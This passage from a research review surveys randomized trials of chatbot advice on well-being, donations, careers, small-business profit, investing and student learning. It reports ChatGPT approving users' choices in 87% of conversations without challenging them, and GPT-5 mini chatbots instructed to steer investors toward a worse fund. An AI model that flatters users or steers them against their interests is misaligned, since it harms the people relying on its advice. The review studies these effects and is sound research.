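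Something like this probably happened, because people who followed advice about their hobbies also improved more than people who did not, and the difference was at least as large as in the groups that got advice about personal problems. If solving those problems had produced the gain, it should have been larger in those groups.

The people who later followed the advice had already improved more than the others by the end of the first conversation, before anyone had a chance to act on it. This early gap must come from the people themselves or from how their conversations went. The gap widened over the following weeks, so acting on the advice may have helped a little, but a good fortnight at work or at home could have had the same effect.

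Asking people whether the advice had made them feel better does not solve the problem. Those who followed it gave answers about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who didn't, and this difference was the same in the advice groups and the hobby group.

### Useless advice, or too little to improve?

These results could mean that the advice was useless, or that there was little room for improvement from a single short conversation, mostly with healthy people.

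Several facts support the second reading. The participants were ordinary adults who picked a problem because the study asked them to. Their well-being scores were very stable, with correlations of at least 0.89 between any two measurements, so the scores mostly reflected lasting differences between people. Someone who took GPT-4o's advice and asked for a pay rise might be much better off in that respect, but their score might barely change because it also covers headaches, friendships and sleep. The trial did not directly measure whether the problem people had discussed got better.

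One conversation may have been too little to help. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), several of whom also worked on the GPT-4o trial, tested repeated conversations in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK politics with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

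After four weeks, the people who had discussed personal topics had slightly worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.11). In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, the topic made no difference a month later, which agrees with the GPT-4o trial. Comparing the two groups suggests that political conversations improved emotional health while personal ones left it unchanged. Kirk and colleagues therefore think it more likely that the personal conversations failed to help than that they caused harm, though they did not randomly assign people to one conversation or many.

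The same trial found that people can rely on a chatbot more without finding it more helpful. On a 100-point scale, people who discussed personal topics rated the chatbot about 4 points less helpful than people who discussed politics. But they scored about 9 points higher on reliance, which included acting on its advice. The gap in reliance grew over the month.

More conversation alone does not seem to help. But most participants again had no serious problem, and the researchers had made many versions of the model unusually warm or unusually cold. Therabot and Kai relieved symptoms compared with a waitlist when users were already distressed, so people with more room to improve might benefit from personal advice too. The two UK trials are good evidence that talking to a general chatbot about everyday problems does not raise overall well-being more than talking to it about something else, but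 much weaker evidence that the advice was useless for the problems themselves. To settle that, researchers would have to recruit people with a pressing problem, such as a dispute with a manager, and check whether it got resolved.

### A real decision about £97

People who judge AI advice usually rate it highly. In *When AI Gives Advice*, by Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026), teachers, counsellors and other people with experience of giving advice compared replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline, without knowing who wrote each reply. They ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human reply, especially when judging long-term benefit. But they were only predicting that benefit, because nobody who needed the advice received it in the study.

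In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) compared ratings of advice with an actual decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize to keep and how much to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. They randomly assigned people to discuss the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide without advice. The final sample was 572 people, of whom about 423 made the decision and the rest gave advice. Each person took part in one session, with no follow-up.

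| Advice from | Average donation (95% confidence interval) | Rating of how convincing the advice was |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 (£21.90 to £29.70) | 5.0 |
| Another participant | £28.30 (£24.50 to £32.20) | 3.5 |
| Nobody | £30.40 (£26.20 to £34.50) | Not applicable |

People rated ChatGPT's advice as much more convincing and of higher quality than the human advisers' advice, and ChatGPT itself as more rational and trustworthy. All four differences were large, between 0.89 and 0.98 standard deviations. But the human advisers were a weak comparison, because they were other online participants with no special expertise and wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, while ChatGPT wrote 525.

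Donations did not differ significantly between the groups. This result does not firmly support the paper's claim that neither kind of advice changes behaviour, because the figures are compatible with ChatGPT reducing the average donation by about £10, a third of what people gave without advice, or raising it by about £1. The evidence that ChatGPT and human advisers had the same effect is somewhat stronger.

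People in the two advice groups had to state a provisional amount before the conversation, and that amount strongly predicted their final decision. Committing to a number first may have made them harder to influence than someone who asks a chatbot with no plan.

ChatGPT gave people little reason to change their minds. It openly or implicitly approved of what the person was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and it never clearly challenged anyone. When ChatGPT suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers asked the model how it would split the money itself, with no user involved, it gave all £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. A test without users would therefore have badly misrepresented the advice people got. Such agreement may affect people in other ways. In experiments reported by Stanford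 (2026), agreeable chatbots left people more convinced that they were right.

This trial measures whether ChatGPT changes people's decisions, but it can't show whether the decisions get better, because there is no correct way to split £97, whereas the Oxford scenarios had correct answers. Someone behind on rent may have good reason to keep it all, and someone comfortably off may have good reason to give it all away. Even if ChatGPT had doubled the average donation, the trial would not have shown that people made better decisions.

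The result also helps explain how three-quarters of people can follow a chatbot's advice without much changing. Someone who plans to give £30, gets ChatGPT's approval and then gives £30 has followed its advice, but would have done the same without it. This was probably true of some people in the GPT-4o trial who said they followed its advice, though the trial cannot show how many.

### Relationships and careers

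For relationships, trials have mostly measured attitudes. After five days of conversations in *Tailored to you*, people who used either an ordinary chatbot or one that remembered past conversations were less comfortable than before asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether chatbots caused the change or people simply answered differently the second time. It also did not measure whether anyone's relationships got better or worse.

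Trials of career advice have come closer to measuring what people do. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults, mostly in the UK and US, to set three goals in one of three ways. One group talked for about 22 minutes with a career coach running on Claude Sonnet, one answered written questions on the same topics, and one only typed in their goals. Two weeks later, participants rated their progress on a seven-point scale.

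The average was 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the written questions and 3.02 with no support. The coach's advantage over no support was 0.33 standard deviations and statistically significant, but its advantage over the written questions was only 0.08 and not significant. As with therapy chatbots and workbooks, most of the benefit disappears when the control group gets something similar on paper. Participants were initially much more willing to recommend the coach than the written questions, but two weeks later that difference was no longer significant.

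The comparison may slightly favor the questionnaire over the coach. The app made people spend at least 20 minutes on the written questions, and 53 people in that group gave up during the first session, so those who stayed may have been more determined. The final analysis included only 323 of the original 517 people. The groups also pursued different kinds of goals, since 40% of the goals set with the coach were unrelated to work, compared with 11% in the questionnaire group.

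People who used the coach felt more accountable for reaching their goals, and Schimpf and colleagues think this is its main advantage over written questions. That is plausible, but people who feel answerable to an app may also be more inclined to tell it that things are going well. Evidence such as job applications sent or courses completed would help show whether they made real progress or only reported it.

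Career advice can have lasting effects without a chatbot. In the field experiment *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects*, job seekers in fields with few vacancies got messages suggesting suitable alternatives. Among unemployed people in the weakest job markets, employment, working hours and income were all 5% to 6% higher after 18 months. The messages gave people specific information about where the jobs were, which a general conversation about a stalled career may not provide.

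The best advice also depends on what is holding someone back. *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases* (2026) describes an experiment with the French public employment service in which many job seekers were held back mainly by pessimism and low effort rather than by too narrow a search. Motivational messages designed for them led them to search harder and improved their chances of finding work.

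Ongoing and planned trials could show whether chatbots can produce similar results. SkillUp's *Learning & Impact* describes a planned randomized test of NavGPT, an AI career tool, that will measure whether users start and complete training courses. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (Baier, 2026), about 4,000 young job seekers get guidance from an AI tool called Compass, a human mentor, both or neither. Compass only recommends a career path to half of its users, but it also helps the other half plan and take the next steps. This comparison tests whether people mainly lack information or help with acting on it. Six to nine months later, Baier will measure employment, earnings and how well each person's job matches their preferences. The trial is due to end in July 2027.

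## Does AI advice improve financial choices and small-business results?

Some decisions about money have a right answer, unlike how to split the £97 in the donation experiment. But returns depend so much on luck that the results may not show whether someone chose well. Someone who puts a whole pension into one company's shares may still end up rich. Researchers therefore often score the decision itself, based on what the person could have known at the time.

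Debt is the simplest case. Suppose someone owes £3,000 on a credit card at 24% interest a year and £1,000 on a bank loan at 6%, and has £1,000 left after the minimum payments. Paying off the loan clears one debt and saves about £60 in interest over the next year, while putting the money towards the card saves about £240. Unless the card has an unusual fee, paying down the card is better by about £180, whatever happens to the stock market.

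Researchers can score other decisions too, though every score leaves something out.

| What researchers check | What counts as better | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dominated choices | Avoiding an option that pays less in every possible case | Most real choices involve a trade-off |
| Fees | Paying less for the same investment | Whether the investment suits the person |
| Diversification | Taking less risk for the same expected return | Whether the person can afford the remaining risk |
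| Debt repayment | Paying off the most expensive debt first | Whether the person borrows again |
| Savings | Having more money set aside | Unpaid bills or new debts elsewhere |
| Business profit | Having more left after costs | Whether the gain lasts |

### A business adviser on WhatsApp

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial to measure profit. The researchers recruited 640 small-business owners in Kenya through Facebook advertisements. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been running the business for a year. The researchers randomly gave 322 of the owners a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. Its instructions were to act as a mentor for Kenyan businesses with little money and to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. More than 85% of the owners given the assistant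 used it at least once.

The other 318 owners got links to business guides from the International Labour Organization. Earlier research had found that people rarely use such guides, and only one owner in the trial mentioned them when describing changes to the business. The researchers chose the guides as a placebo, so the trial compares AI advice with almost no help. It can't show whether the assistant was better or worse than a human mentor.

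According to the online appendix by Otis and colleagues, the trial ran from May to November 2023. Owners reported their revenue and profit in three surveys before the assistant became available and four over the following two months, and 97% completed all four later surveys. The researchers combined weekly and monthly revenue and profit into one index.

On average, the assistant made no clear difference. The index was 0.05 standard deviations higher with the assistant (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.16). Monthly profits after the start averaged 25,987 Kenyan shillings (about $160) with the assistant and 25,699 without it.

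Otis and colleagues consider this null result informative because earlier trials of AI on work tasks had found effects of up to 0.40. But profits vary widely between small businesses. If the effect on monthly profit matched the effect on the index, the interval would run from a loss of about 7% to a gain of about 17%. The trial therefore cannot rule out a 10% gain, which many owners would welcome.

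The average also seems to combine opposite effects on weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses were below the median before the trial, the index was 0.09 standard deviations lower with the assistant (−0.15 to −0.03). Among those above the median, it was 0.19 higher (−0.02 to 0.38). *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the published version, reports that weaker businesses did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant and that stronger ones "may have benefited by over 15%".

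### Did weaker owners pick the wrong advice?

The researchers think the results differed because the two groups acted on different parts of much the same advice. Weaker and stronger owners asked similar numbers of questions on similar topics, and a statistical model could not predict from the messages which group an owner belonged to. Stronger owners described changes that fitted their own business, such as renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe. Weaker owners more often described cutting prices or paying for advertising, both of which lose money if sales don't rise enough.

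One of the weaker owners, a milk seller, wrote that a supplier had raised prices and that customers were leaving because the seller had done the same. The assistant's suggestions included bulk discounts and occasional buy-one-get-one-free offers, which could easily hurt a business with rising costs. The seller later tried yoghurt, another of its suggestions, and reported that it hadn't worked.

The split is worth taking seriously because the researchers registered the comparison in advance, and the result remained statistically significant after they corrected for also testing differences by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. It is also surprising, because AI had helped weaker workers most in earlier trials of narrow tasks such as writing.

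But the gain among stronger owners is uncertain in the researchers' own analysis, and all the profits are self-reported. Stronger owners were more likely to mention or thank the assistant when describing their businesses, so some may have reported better results out of gratitude. Gratitude would not explain the losses among weaker owners. The split between the two groups is weakest on a logarithm-like scale, which gives more weight to percentage changes, but Otis and colleagues argue that this scale distorts values near zero.

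The explanation for the split is less certain than the split itself. Among weaker owners, 41% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising, and the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. But 55% of the stronger owners in the control group mentioned them too, so discounts and advertising can't be bad for business in general. They may have suited the weaker businesses badly. The trial can't show that these changes caused the losses, because the researchers did not randomly assign which suggestions owners followed.

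The explanation has also changed. In a February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues thought weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks. Delecourt, one of the researchers, reported in an early workshop abstract that stronger owners gained just over 20%. Every version has found that stronger owners gained and weaker owners did worse, but the size and cause of the difference are less certain.

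The researchers are more confident in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, an article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, where they describe the owner's judgment as the key factor and give the 15% gain without the "may". They still make sensible suggestions, which are to give the assistant more information about the business, such as its finances, and to warn users about tactics that destroy profit margins. In the trial, they had already warned owners that the assistant could be wrong and told them to think carefully before acting, but this general warning evidently did not prevent the losses.

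### Are other business trials finding the same?

No published trial has yet repeated the Kenyan experiment. The closest is under way in Uganda. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial that gives half of 332 entrepreneurs in Kampala a customised LLM from November 2025 to November 2026. The researchers will measure sales and profits. A full year should show more than the two months in Kenya, but the trial is only about half as large, so it may be too small to confirm a difference between weaker and stronger owners. The researchers registered the trial about six months after the advice began.

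IPA, a research organisation that runs trials on poverty, is helping to test a voice chatbot and a training programme with 1,200 small-business owners in Tanzania. The pilot covers borrowing as well as business decisions.

*Mapping AI into Production* reports a much more favourable result from a field experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Those that learned how other firms had reorganised their work around AI found 44% more uses for it than the control group and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, with the largest gains among the most successful firms. The experiment tested the effect of teaching firms where to use AI, so it doesn't show that an AI system gives good business advice. Like the Kenyan trial, it suggests that the benefits may go mostly to firms that are already doing well.

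### Choosing between a good fund and a bad one

The clearest test of investment advice uses a choice with a correct answer. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an online experiment run in April and May 2026. Participants first decided how much to invest from an income of 100 units per period. They then chose between two providers that tracked the same invented stock index. Provider A took 2 units from each purchase and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units from each purchase and 3% of the final value.

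The final value is (amount invested − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index. For someone who invests 100 units per period, Provider A gives 98 × 0.91 = 89.2 and Provider B gives 94 × 0.97 = 91.2, before growth. Growth is the same for both, so B is better whether the index rises or falls. For someone who invests 45 units, A is better because it gives 39.1, compared with 37.8 for B.

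Some participants got no advice, while others consulted either another participant or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly instructed each chatbot to promote one of the providers, and paid each human adviser a commission if the investor chose a particular provider. Without advice, 64% of people chose the better provider.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the worse one |
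|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no stated connection | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot described as the person's bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Another participant on commission | 80% | 49% |

The neutral chatbot produced a gain of about 24 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and a loss of about 29 when it promoted the worse one. Both effects are large and fairly precisely estimated. Telling people that the bank could profit from their choice made no clear difference. The overall average for the neutral chatbot was about 61%, and if the researchers had reported only that figure, they might have concluded that the chatbot had no effect.

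This experiment measures how well a chatbot can steer people, because no group got one designed just to help. The closest match to honest advice is the group whose chatbot promoted the better provider. In a separate test without users, GPT-5 mini identified the better provider 99% of the time when asked to, so a chatbot with no instruction to sell would probably have helped most people. Still, 13% of investors rejected correct advice. The experiment lasted one session and participants earned an average of only £4.46, including a fixed £2.50, so people may be more careful with their own savings.

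*My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, a field experiment by Yang, Bauer and colleagues with real customers of a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI system with advice from a human adviser and the AI together. Greubel and colleagues cite it as evidence that adding a human can make customers more willing to follow AI advice. The AI was a system built for this task, not a general chatbot. The comparison can't show whether either kind of advice is better than none.

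### Pension advice that changes the risk

Most investment choices have no option that is best in every case. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions in spring 2024. Each employee divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, saw an AI system's recommendation and could then change the allocation. A bonus depended on how their portfolio performed. The study did not follow up with them later.

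The researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o the same product information and randomly assigned people to receive GPT-4 Turbo's risky recommendation or GPT-4o's cautious one. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. For example, if one recommendation put 70% into high-risk products and the other put 30%, people's own holdings would end up about 15 percentage points apart. 81% of participants changed their portfolio, and those who did typically moved about halfway towards the advice. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference.

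The risky advice raised people's expected returns, but it also raised their risk. The researchers found no difference in the Sharpe ratio, which divides the expected return above that of a safe investment by how much the return varies. The choice of model therefore changed how much risk people took, but didn't get them a better return for that risk. Everyone got advice, so the experiment can't show whether either recommendation was better than no advice. Still, someone's retirement savings could plausibly depend on which model they ask.

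Robo-advice, older software that recommends or manages a portfolio, has a better record on diversification. Choi and colleagues cite Rossi and Utkus (2024), who found that it improved diversification and returns relative to risk. Investors with poorly diversified portfolios gained most, unlike the weaker business owners in Kenya. Choi and colleagues also cite Bianchi and Brière, who found that robo-advice in employee savings plans made people pay more attention to their investments and trade more.

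These services often keep advising people or make the trades for them, so customers don't have to pick out the useful suggestions and act on them. Investors also usually choose whether to sign up, which could bias the comparison. The results are encouraging for software that manages investments but are weak evidence about the effects of talking to a chatbot.

### Better beliefs and better recommendations

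A chatbot might also help by correcting false beliefs about money. In three experiments reported in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), people discussed their own financial misconceptions with an LLM. In one experiment, when the researchers instructed the LLM to correct the misconception, people's agreement with the misconception fell by about 49 points more, on a scale from −100 to 100, than in a group that did an unrelated task. In another experiment, the change lasted at least 10 days.

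When the LLM had no instruction to correct anything, average agreement barely changed. But 27.6% of people became at least 5 points more convinced of their misconception, compared with 10.8% after the unrelated task, so others must have become less convinced. When the researchers asked GPT-4o about such beliefs directly, its answers agreed with some of the misconceptions. Ordinary users rarely ask a chatbot to argue with them, so the version without the instruction may be closer to everyday use. These experiments measured beliefs, so they don't show what people would do with their money.

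Newer models can give good general recommendations. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) collected people's questions and worked out what would happen if those people followed GPT-5.2's answers. They would hold more diversified funds, take less investment risk as they aged and build up larger savings. MIT Sloan reports some weaknesses, such as advising people who lose a job to cut spending too sharply, even when they have savings.

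The calculation assumes that people do everything the model recommends. In the Korean experiment, people moved only about halfway toward the recommendations, and in Kenya, business owners chose among many suggestions, with mixed results. *AI Financial Advice* does not establish whether LLM recommendations change real financial decisions.

### Missing evidence on household wealth

No published randomized trial appears to show whether people who get LLM advice have more savings, less debt or greater wealth a year later. Evidence on insurance and tax decisions is missing too. This is a serious gap because many retail investors already use AI. Greubel and colleagues cite a survey in which 54% of 836 UK retail investors had used it to find investment information.

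Banks and app companies could fill much of this gap in the evidence. Bank of America reported nearly 50 million users of its virtual assistant, Erica, by August 2025. Erica doesn't use an LLM. A bank that adds an LLM adviser could offer it to randomly chosen customers first, then compare their fees, overdrafts and balances with other customers' a year later.

Companies usually publish results that are closer to marketing than to research. SaverLife, a US organisation that helps people save, reports that a randomized test of its AI-powered Navigator found nearly 50% higher retention after seven weeks. This means more people kept using the service, but they may not have saved more money.

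Companies have reasons to keep better data to themselves. A trial that found no benefit would make the product harder to sell, and one that found harm could attract regulators or lawsuits. Account records are also private, and each company sees only part of a household's finances. If a chatbot persuades someone to use £1,000 of savings to pay off a credit card from another bank, the bank that holds the savings may see only that the balance fell.

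*The Impact of AI Integration in Personal Finance Education* is a trial that randomly assigns about 70 university course sections. Researchers plan to track borrowing and missed payments among students who agree, using credit records, which can show debts across several lenders. Because the trial tests a course that includes AI, even a clear improvement would not show how much the AI's advice contributed.

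## Do students learn more with AI help once the help is taken away?

Someone choosing a pension fund may not care whether they could have chosen it alone, but students usually have to sit exams without help. Education trials therefore need to separate performance (what students can do with the AI) from learning (what they can still do later without it). If a chatbot solves a homework problem, performance improves even if the student learns nothing.

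Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026), in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, searched more than 800 papers relevant to schools and found only 20 with strong causal evidence. Students did better on maths practice, programming and writing while they had AI, but results were mixed when they worked without it.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a trial in a course on mathematical proof. Researchers randomly gave 75 students earlier access to an AI chatbot and homework feedback than another 78. Homework scores improved with the AI, but scores on a midterm exam without it did not differ significantly. The early group averaged 70.0 and the other group 71.5.

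### Better practice, worse exams

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024, published in *PNAS* in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 pupils in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils worked through practice problems and sat a closed-book exam without laptops. Each exam question closely matched a practice problem.

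The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice, all with the same amount of time. The control group had textbooks and notes. Another group also had GPT Base, a GPT-4 chatbot much like ChatGPT. The last group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was told to give hints and never the full solution. Teachers had also given it the correct solutions, common mistakes and ways to respond to them.

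| Group | Practice mark out of 100 | Exam mark out of 100, without AI | Exam difference from control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | −5.4 (−9.7 to −1.1) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | −0.4 (−2.9 to +2.1) |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%, or about 0.2 standard deviations. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice marks and left exam marks almost unchanged. The confidence interval for its effect on exam marks rules out a gain of more than about two marks. Pupils with only textbooks had the lowest practice marks but did at least as well as the others on the exam.

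Most pupils used GPT Base to get answers. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, reports that these pupils most often began a conversation by pasting in the question or asking for the answer. Pupils using GPT Tutor wrote more messages than those using GPT Base, and by the fourth session they most often began with their own attempt at an answer.

GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. The results suggest that these errors did not teach pupils the wrong method. Errors in reasoning lowered practice marks on the problems where they were common, but did not clearly lower marks on the matching exam questions. Pupils also lost about as many practice marks to GPT Base's arithmetic errors, which they should have been able to spot, as to its errors in reasoning. Bastani and colleagues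 conclude that pupils were mostly copying. If so, a current model that is nearly always right would raise practice marks further without preventing the harm.

Pupils with GPT Base did not notice the harm. They rated their learning and exam performance no lower than the control group rated its own. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, though they had not. Both groups were also willing to give up more exam time than the control group in exchange for AI help, about two minutes more with GPT Base and almost four more with GPT Tutor. Pupils' ratings would have been a poor guide for improving the tutor.

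The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial does not show how much pupils remembered at the end of the year. It also compared GPT Base with GPT Tutor, which combined hints, teachers' solutions and advice on common mistakes, so it isn't clear which of these prevented the harm.

### Programmers learning a new library

Adults who learn on the job face a similar problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

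The AI group scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which was probably good practice.

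The AI group was not significantly faster on average, because some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But everyone with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it did not.

Among those with AI, quiz scores varied widely with how people used it.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
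| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Started with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

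Shen and Tamkin randomized access to the assistant, but people chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The groups in this table, which is often the most quoted part of the study, are also very small.

The programmers may have been better judges of their own learning than the Turkish pupils, since those who worked without AI reported learning more. But the instructions may have exaggerated the harm. The researchers told everyone to finish as fast as possible and paid a flat fee, so participants had little reason to learn the library. The quiz followed immediately, and the study did not test whether the AI group caught up later.

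### Short experiments that disagree

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) also reports evidence of harm, from randomized experiments with 1,222 people. Participants given AI help did better on maths and reading tasks while they had it. Once it was taken away, they did worse and gave up more often than participants who had not had AI.

An ordinary chatbot can sometimes help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it under supervision, with or without off-the-shelf AI. Students who had used AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

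In an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 334 university students had 25 minutes to prepare for an economics exam, with payment for good marks. Some had only textbook material. Others also had an AI tutor based on GPT-4, either throughout or only after reading on their own for a while. The tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations on average, and students with constant access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who had to read alone first.

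These results may differ because the AI replaced different kinds of work. The Turkish exam tested whether pupils could solve the same kind of problem that GPT Base had just solved for them. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which is useful preparation for a test about the topic. Fischer's students were also reading to understand a text, and a tutor that could immediately explain a difficult passage may have saved them time. If so, AI reduces learning when it does the work the exam will require, and can increase learning when it removes other work. No trial here tested this explanation directly, and the experiments differed in their participants and incentives.

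### When AI tutoring raises scores

Four well-known trials found gains, though their control groups got very different amounts of teaching. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI physics tutor at Harvard. *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) tested an LLM that advises human tutors during lessons. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated an after-school programme in Nigeria. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) ran in UK schools and tested a model trained for teaching.

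| Trial | AI | Control group | Did the control group get equal teaching time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and colleagues | PS2 Pal, a custom tutor running on GPT-4 | A class on the same material | Yes, and the AI group used less time |
| *Tutor CoPilot* | Suggestions from an LLM to the human tutor | Human tutoring without the suggestions | Yes |
| LearnLM Team | LearnLM, with a human tutor checking each message | A human tutor alone, or a written hint | Similar with the tutor, much less with the hint |
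| De Simone and colleagues | Microsoft Copilot, running on GPT-4 | No after-school programme | No |

The Harvard trial has the strongest comparison. In autumn 2023, 194 undergraduates learned one physics topic with PS2 Pal and another in class, in consecutive weeks. They learned significantly more with the tutor, in less time. According to KQED, students in the class worked on problems with their peers while the lecturer gave feedback, and PS2 Pal used the same activities and the lecturer's feedback notes. PS2 Pal encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer.

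Extra teaching time therefore can't explain the Harvard gain. But students with the tutor could work at their own pace, which might have helped even without an LLM. The trial shows that a well-prepared AI lesson can beat a good class, but it covered only two lessons, so it doesn't show that a whole course of them would.

Pupils whose tutors had access to Tutor CoPilot were 4 percentage points more likely to master a lesson's topic. Both groups had human tutors, so the gain came from the AI's advice and not from extra lessons. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) notes that the suggestions led tutors to ask more guiding questions and reveal fewer answers. The trial did not measure year-end test scores, but a rough calculation in *Tutor CoPilot* suggests that they would rise by only 0.024 standard deviations. The tool costs about $20 per tutor per year,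 so even a gain that small might be good value.

In the LearnLM trial, a large advantage shrank quickly once pupils moved on. From May to June 2025, 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 worked through maths units on Eedi's website. When they got the first question of a unit wrong, they received either a written hint or a chat with a tutor, then tried the same question again. The website randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM supervised by a human tutor.

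| Support | Correct on the same question | Correct on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM with a supervising tutor | 93.0% | 66.2% |

Human tutors beat written hints by 26 points on the same question but by less than 5 points on the next topic. The supervised AI, LearnLM, did 5.5 points better than human tutors on the next topic, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4. The LearnLM Team calls this a clear advantage and puts the chance that the AI was better at 93.6%. The result is promising but not conclusive, particularly since the team describes the trial as exploratory.

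The trial also tested LearnLM only with supervisors checking its messages. They sent about three-quarters of the messages with little or no change, and found only five factual errors among 3,617 drafts. They most often stepped in to stop LearnLM from questioning pupils for too long. One tutor described pupils who already had the right answer and wanted to move on. Without supervision, some of these pupils might have given up.

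De Simone and colleagues studied first-year senior secondary pupils in Nigeria who used Copilot in 12 after-school sessions over six weeks. The pupils' scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, partly because they had learned about the tool they were using. Their scores in English, the main outcome, rose by 0.23 standard deviations.

The comparison cannot separate the effect of Copilot from that of the extra lessons. Twelve sessions with a teacher and a textbook might have helped as much, or nearly as much. Jaiyeola, in *AI seen reducing students’ two-year work to six weeks*, reports the gain as 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling, but this conversion makes any programme look impressive where pupils normally learn little in a year. The result is useful to a government deciding whether to fund the whole programme, but much less useful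 for deciding whether to spend the money on AI or on teachers.

A trial in English schools has a milder version of the same problem. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) compared Medly, an AI tutoring platform, with pupils' usual revision for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16. Pupils given Medly scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a later test (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.48). But 31% of pupils did not take that test, with more dropping out of the control group, and pupils doing their "usual revision" may have worked hard or not revised at all.

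If an AI tutor gets students to practise more, the extra time is a real benefit, though it can also be a flaw in the comparison. The Hechinger Report describes a University of Pennsylvania study in which students on a Python course practised about twice as long when AI personalised their problems. A trial should report extra practice separately from any gain in how much students learn per hour.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students in summer 2026 on questions like those in the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school. Students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, then took a new test without help. The AI groups gained about 6 percentage points more than the video group (4 to 8) and 0.6 points less than the group with human tutors (90% confidence interval from 2.2 less to 1.0 more).

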